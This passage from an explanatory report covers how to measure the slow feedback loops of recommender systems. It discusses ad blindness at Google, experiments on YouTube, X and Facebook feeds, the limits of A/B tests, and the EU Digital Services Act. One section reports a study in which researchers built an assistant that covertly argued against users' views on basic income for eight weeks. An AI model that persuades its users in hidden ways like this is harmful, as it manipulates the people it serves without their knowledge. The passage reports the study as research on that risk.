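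A lender could use a version of the method to measure how much a refusal lowers an applicant's later credit score, the number that reversed the policy ranking in the one-round lending model. Small random changes to scores would affect decisions only near the cut-off, where the lender has little reason to prefer one applicant to another. The lender would then follow these applicants for a few years, whether it approved or refused them. Following the refused applicants would be harder than randomizing the scores, because they may never return.

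### Separating slow learning from the immediate effect

Google has measured ads blindness in live users, who gradually stop clicking on adverts after seeing many poor ones. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains why running an A/B test for longer did not isolate this effect. The immediate effect of showing more adverts varies with the season and with other changes to the system, and even small variations can hide the slower effect. The team found it practically impossible to correct for these variations with a model.

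In a hypothetical example, extra adverts immediately raise clicks by 10% but eventually make users 12% less willing to click. Each day, their willingness falls by a sixtieth of the remaining drop.

| Day | 0 | 14 | 90 | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate effect | +10% | +10% | +10% | +10% |
| Change in willingness to click | 0% | −2.5% | −9.4% | −12% |
| Combined effect on clicks | +10% | +7.2% | −0.3% | −3.2% |

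The extra adverts would look beneficial in a two-week test but show almost no effect in a three-month test, and nobody could tell from the total whether clicks would fall further.

Google's solution was to compare groups that see the same adverts today but saw different ones in the past.

| Comparison | Adverts today | Adverts before | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A/B test | Different | Different | Immediate and learned effects together |
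| Post-period | Normal for both groups | Different | Learned effect, once the trial is over |
| Fresh daily group | Extra for both groups | Different | Learned effect, while the trial is running |

In the post-period, everyone went back to normal adverts, so any remaining difference in clicks came from earlier experience. For the daily comparison, Google picked a new random set of users each day, showed them the extra adverts for that day only, and compared them with users who had seen extra adverts all along. It tracked users through cookies, small files that identify a browser.

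Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number and ranking of adverts. In each case, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. Curves with the same learning rate fitted all ten reasonably well. This is how a stock behaves when it closes a constant fraction of its remaining gap each day:

dW/dt = (W* − W) / τ

Here W is willingness to click, W* is the level it is approaching, and τ is the adjustment time. The experiments therefore gave both the direction and the speed of one link, from the adverts people see to how they respond. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the quality of the adverts people had previously seen or clicked, including the quality of the pages they linked to, drove the change.

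Google acted on the results by giving users' satisfaction more weight in its advert auction in 2011. It also cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which the team reports had a positive effect on both users and the business. This is the strongest example here of a company measuring a slow feedback loop and changing a product because of it. However, the account is Google's own, and it concerns clicks, which Google records continuously, unlike changes in users' political views or wellbeing.

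Each trial lasted about three months, so the team had few results for building a model to predict the slow effects of future changes. The model worked for a fairly wide range of changes to the advert system, but the effects of changes to the page design were much harder to predict. Three months of data also cannot show a second process that takes years, such as advertisers leaving. Hohnhold and colleagues point out that user experiments are not suited to measuring how advertisers and publishers react.

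Facebook's trial with borderline nudity had no post-period, which is why it could not show whether tastes had drifted.

### How strongly recommendations and viewing drive each other

In one reinforcing loop, a recommender's suggestions affect what people watch, which in turn affects what it recommends next. Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, estimated both effects among frequent YouTube users in the United States. They recruited 2,142 people to install a browser extension for four weeks and analysed data from the 1,188 who were active enough. For one group, the extension played news videos in a hidden tab every ten minutes for two weeks, so that YouTube's algorithm would treat these users as interested in news.

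| News as a share of | Week 1 | Weeks 2 and 3 (hidden videos) | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 7.9% | 16.4% | 19.0% |
| Videos watched | 4.5% | 18.7% | 8.7% |

The share of news in the recommendations stayed high for at least a week after the hidden videos stopped, as expected if the viewing history acts as a stock. News viewing fell by more than half in the same week, so that share cannot by itself explain how much news people watched.

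The team also compared each day with the next. A 1% rise in the share of news recommended led to a 0.16% rise in the share watched, and a 1% rise in the share watched led to a 0.02% rise in the share recommended. Multiplying the two gives a loop gain of just 0.0032, but this counts only the effect of one day on the next. If a day's viewing kept raising recommendations by the same amount for a month, the gain would be about 0.1, and it would take more than 300 such days to reach 1. A runaway in news viewing therefore looks unlikely, at least for these users. The day-to-day estimates are less reliable than the experiment's results, since interest in a big news story can raise both viewing and recommendations. The loop may also be stronger for content that people find harder to resist than news.

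### From viewing to opinions

The next link is the effect of what people watch on what they believe. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments on this effect, with 8,883 people using a site built to look like YouTube. In three of them, participants watched up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, some people got two recommendations from each side of the debate, while others got three from the side of the video they had just watched and one from the other. In the fourth, the researchers chose the videos and made some sequences increasingly extreme.

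The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. The share of liberal videos rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 points among conservatives. Attitudes hardly changed. Most estimates were indistinguishable from zero, and the few detectable shifts in policy views in the first three experiments were 0.03 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The sessions averaged 23 minutes, and the team says the results do not rule out effects of long exposure. They bound the inflow to a stock of opinion but do not measure the outflow. Suppose each session shifts a person's view by 0.002, far too little for these experiments to detect. If nothing wears off, 100 sessions shift it by 0.2, a fifth of the scale. If 5% of the accumulated shift wears off between sessions, it never exceeds 0.04. A modeller therefore needs to know how quickly an effect fades as well as how large it is on the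 first day. The recommendations also depended only on the last video, so the experiments could not test a longer feedback loop that builds on a person's history.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on X, formerly Twitter, in which the algorithm's effect behaved like a stock that does not drain when its inflow stops. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid American users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of accounts they followed. The main sample was 4,965 people. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, it raised the share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable by 5.5 percentage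 points. Among people who already used the algorithm, switching it off had no comparable effect.

The accounts a person follows may explain the difference. Users who switched to the algorithm were more likely to start following conservative activists. The share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was then 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of users who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off stops it from suggesting new accounts but does not remove the ones a user already follows.

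An earlier large study of Facebook and Instagram, run during the 2020 election, replaced algorithmic feeds with chronological ones and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. This result does not justify setting the algorithm's influence to zero in a model, because the users had already spent years with the algorithm and, as the X experiment suggests, its effect may persist after it is turned off. But the people in the X experiment who had chosen the chronological feed may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not see, so turning the algorithm on and then off for the same people would be a better test of persistence. Neither turning the algorithm on nor turning it off had a significant effect on how people in the X experiment felt about the opposing party, so the experiment gives little support to a model of that kind of polarization.

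The longest of these trials did change such feelings slightly. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to reorder, remove or add posts on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. It assigned 9,386 people to the normal feed or to one of five alternatives, which favoured material such as constructive posts or balanced news. Averaged over the five, hostility between party supporters fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other fell by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, compared with growth of about 0.6 points a year in the United States.

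Time spent fell a little on Facebook and Reddit and rose on X, and users reported slightly worse experiences. If worse experiences drive people away, their departures would create a balancing loop on a platform that adopted such a ranking. The trial was not designed to measure that loop. Stray and colleagues think six months was probably long enough for users to finish adjusting. That is reasonable for each user's own response, but friends and creators still saw and produced much the same material as before.

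### Eight weeks of slow persuasion

The closest test of slow, hidden influence used a chatbot, not a recommender. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an assistant and gave 3,160 Americans four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Everyone else had an ordinary assistant, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

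The eight weeks moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points. The eight-week effect was small partly because many users never received the persuasion. Even after the team added features to encourage talk about the economy, 40% of users in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered the topic. But people with more chances for the topic to come up had over twice as many persuasive conversations and were no more persuaded.

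For a model of slow harm, it matters most whether the 0.034 effect would keep growing. If the same amount accumulated every eight weeks and nothing faded, it would reach about 0.22 in a year. Weekly surveys gave no clear sign of growth, but they could easily have missed it, because steady growth to 0.034 would add only about 0.004 a week and each weekly estimate had a standard error of at least 0.017.

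A side experiment suggests how fast the effect fades. When the researchers paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that favoured it, opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later, a loss of about 16% a week. If the shift in views on basic income faded at the same rate and the dose were constant, eight weeks would already have produced about three quarters of the final effect, which would level off near 0.05. This estimate is rough because the topic was different, the three-week figure is uncertain and the dose rose towards the end, but it makes a year-long build-up to 0.22 look less likely.

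Users with the persuasive assistant were also more likely to call it biased and less willing to keep using it, which suggests a balancing loop, although they did not use it significantly less during the trial. The result does not transfer directly to recommenders, because a chatbot can persuade people unnoticed only when a suitable conversation comes up, whereas a recommender chooses what to show every time someone opens the page.

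### What an A/B test cannot see

These field experiments all changed the system for a small share of its users, so they are good at measuring how individuals respond but poor at measuring feedback loops that involve all users. Suppose a new feature directly adds 2 minutes a day to viewing. The recommender trains on all users together, and whenever average viewing rises by 1 minute, the retrained version adds 0.8 minutes for everyone. The table shows where viewing settles.

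| Share of users with the feature | Extra minutes with it | Extra minutes without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.08 | 0.08 | 2 |
| 50% | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 100% | 10 | | |

The A/B test shows a gain of 2 minutes regardless of its length or number of participants, but launching the feature adds 10. With a balancing loop, the test would instead overestimate the effect. If the retrained version removed half a minute for each extra minute of average viewing, the launch would add only 1.3 minutes. The Netflix finding that decisions at two weeks usually match those at two months doesn't rule out these errors, because both decisions use the same two groups.

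The Los Angeles policing trial had the same weakness, since the algorithm and the human analyst worked from shared crime records. A similar problem arises when users influence one another. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot estimate what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed. They expect a larger reduction in hostility, because less polarized users share less polarizing posts and creators would adapt to the new ranking. This is plausible, but creators might also learn to make posts that only appear constructive, and they have no reason to do either for a few thousand volunteers.

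An average can also be misleading when it improves because badly served people have left, as in the service with two groups of users. A long trial should therefore include everyone who started it, not just those still active.

Gauthier and colleagues warn that a platform can change its algorithm during a trial without telling outside researchers. This becomes more likely the longer a trial lasts, so researchers who wait for a slow effect to appear will be less sure what caused it.

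Companies can reduce some of these problems by keeping a holdout group, a set of users who get none of the tested changes. They often do this to measure the combined effect of many launches. Collis, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, describes a nine-year experiment that used Facebook's holdout group, so trials can last as long as some of the harms in question. But if a model trained on all users chooses the holdout group's recommendations, the drift still affects that group.

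A better design would train a separate model in each region and apply the change to half of the regions, as with the policing districts. Its precision depends on the number of regions, not users. If viewing in different regions typically diverges by 5% a year for unrelated reasons, a comparison of ten regions with ten others has a standard error of about 2.2% after a year, even with millions of users in each. This comparison could detect a large runaway loop but not a slow one. Separate models may also work less well because each has less data. People still have friends in other regions, so the change may affect the comparison regions too.

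### Forecasts that prompt action

A good forecast of harm should lead someone to prevent it, which makes the forecast harder to check. In the diet-video example, the three models forecast a share of 9% to 37% in month 18 if the company did nothing, but 4% to 6% if it halved the initial growth rate. If the company halves the rate and the share turns out to be 5%, the result is close to all three forecasts, so it gives almost no information about which model was right or how much harm the company avoided.

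Critics could then call the 37% forecast a false alarm, and its author could call the outcome a success, but neither would have much evidence. Over many forecasts, warnings that people ignore are the easiest to check, so a model's public record may depend partly on which warnings people took seriously.

Forecasts can also alter behaviour without any official decision. Wager and colleagues mention that a prediction of economic growth may make businesses confident enough to produce that growth. They also cite the concern that a measure of financial risk stops working once regulators rely on it, because banks learn to game it. A published forecast that a platform will lose its smaller creators could persuade some of them to leave early, or push the platform to support them.

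A modeller who publishes separate forecasts for acting and not acting before anyone decides can fairly test the forecast for the chosen action. The COVID-19 scenario hub did this with its assumptions about vaccines. Testing the forecast for not acting requires a place where the action was not taken. A company could introduce a remedy region by region in random order, which gives temporary comparison groups without permanently denying the remedy to anyone. If the forecast harm is severe, even a short delay may be hard to justify.

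### Who can run the tests, and what the law requires

Only the operator of a system can add noise to its predictions, train separate models or keep a holdout group for years. Outside researchers use other methods, all of which have limitations. Browser extensions work mainly on desktop computers, but most people use social media on their phones. Paying people to change a setting works only if the platform offers one, and an experiment on X had to rely on most participants' own reports that they had complied. A mock site gives researchers full control but lacks the user's history and friends.

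The European Union's Digital Services Act gives outsiders some help. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess systemic risks at least once a year, and before they introduce features likely to critically affect those risks. The risks include harm to elections, fundamental rights, public health, children and people's wellbeing, and the companies must consider how their recommender systems contribute. They must also take reasonable steps to reduce the risks, pay for independent audits and publish reports.

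The Act also lets approved researchers request internal data through a national regulator if they need it to study these risks or the remedies. Detailed rules for such requests took effect in October 2025, and they list A/B test results as an example of data researchers may request. This could help modellers a great deal, since a platform may already have run the experiment needed to estimate an uncertain number in their model. But researchers cannot use this right to make a platform run new experiments, such as retraining separate models or withholding a feature from half its regions. These duties also do not cover most of the allocation systems discussed here, such as those of lenders, hospitals and police forces.

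The EU's Digital Services Act does not require platforms to use a dynamic model. The risk assessments that large platforms began publishing in late 2024 mostly rate each risk by likelihood and severity and describe the company's safeguards. None appears to include a stock-and-flow model or a numerical forecast of how a harm would build up over several years. A rating of "medium" two years in a row could mean that a harm is stable or that it is growing slowly within the same category. If each report gave a measured level of each harm, a forecast for the following year and the reasons for any change to the recommender, the next report's measurements could be used to test the forecast out of sample.
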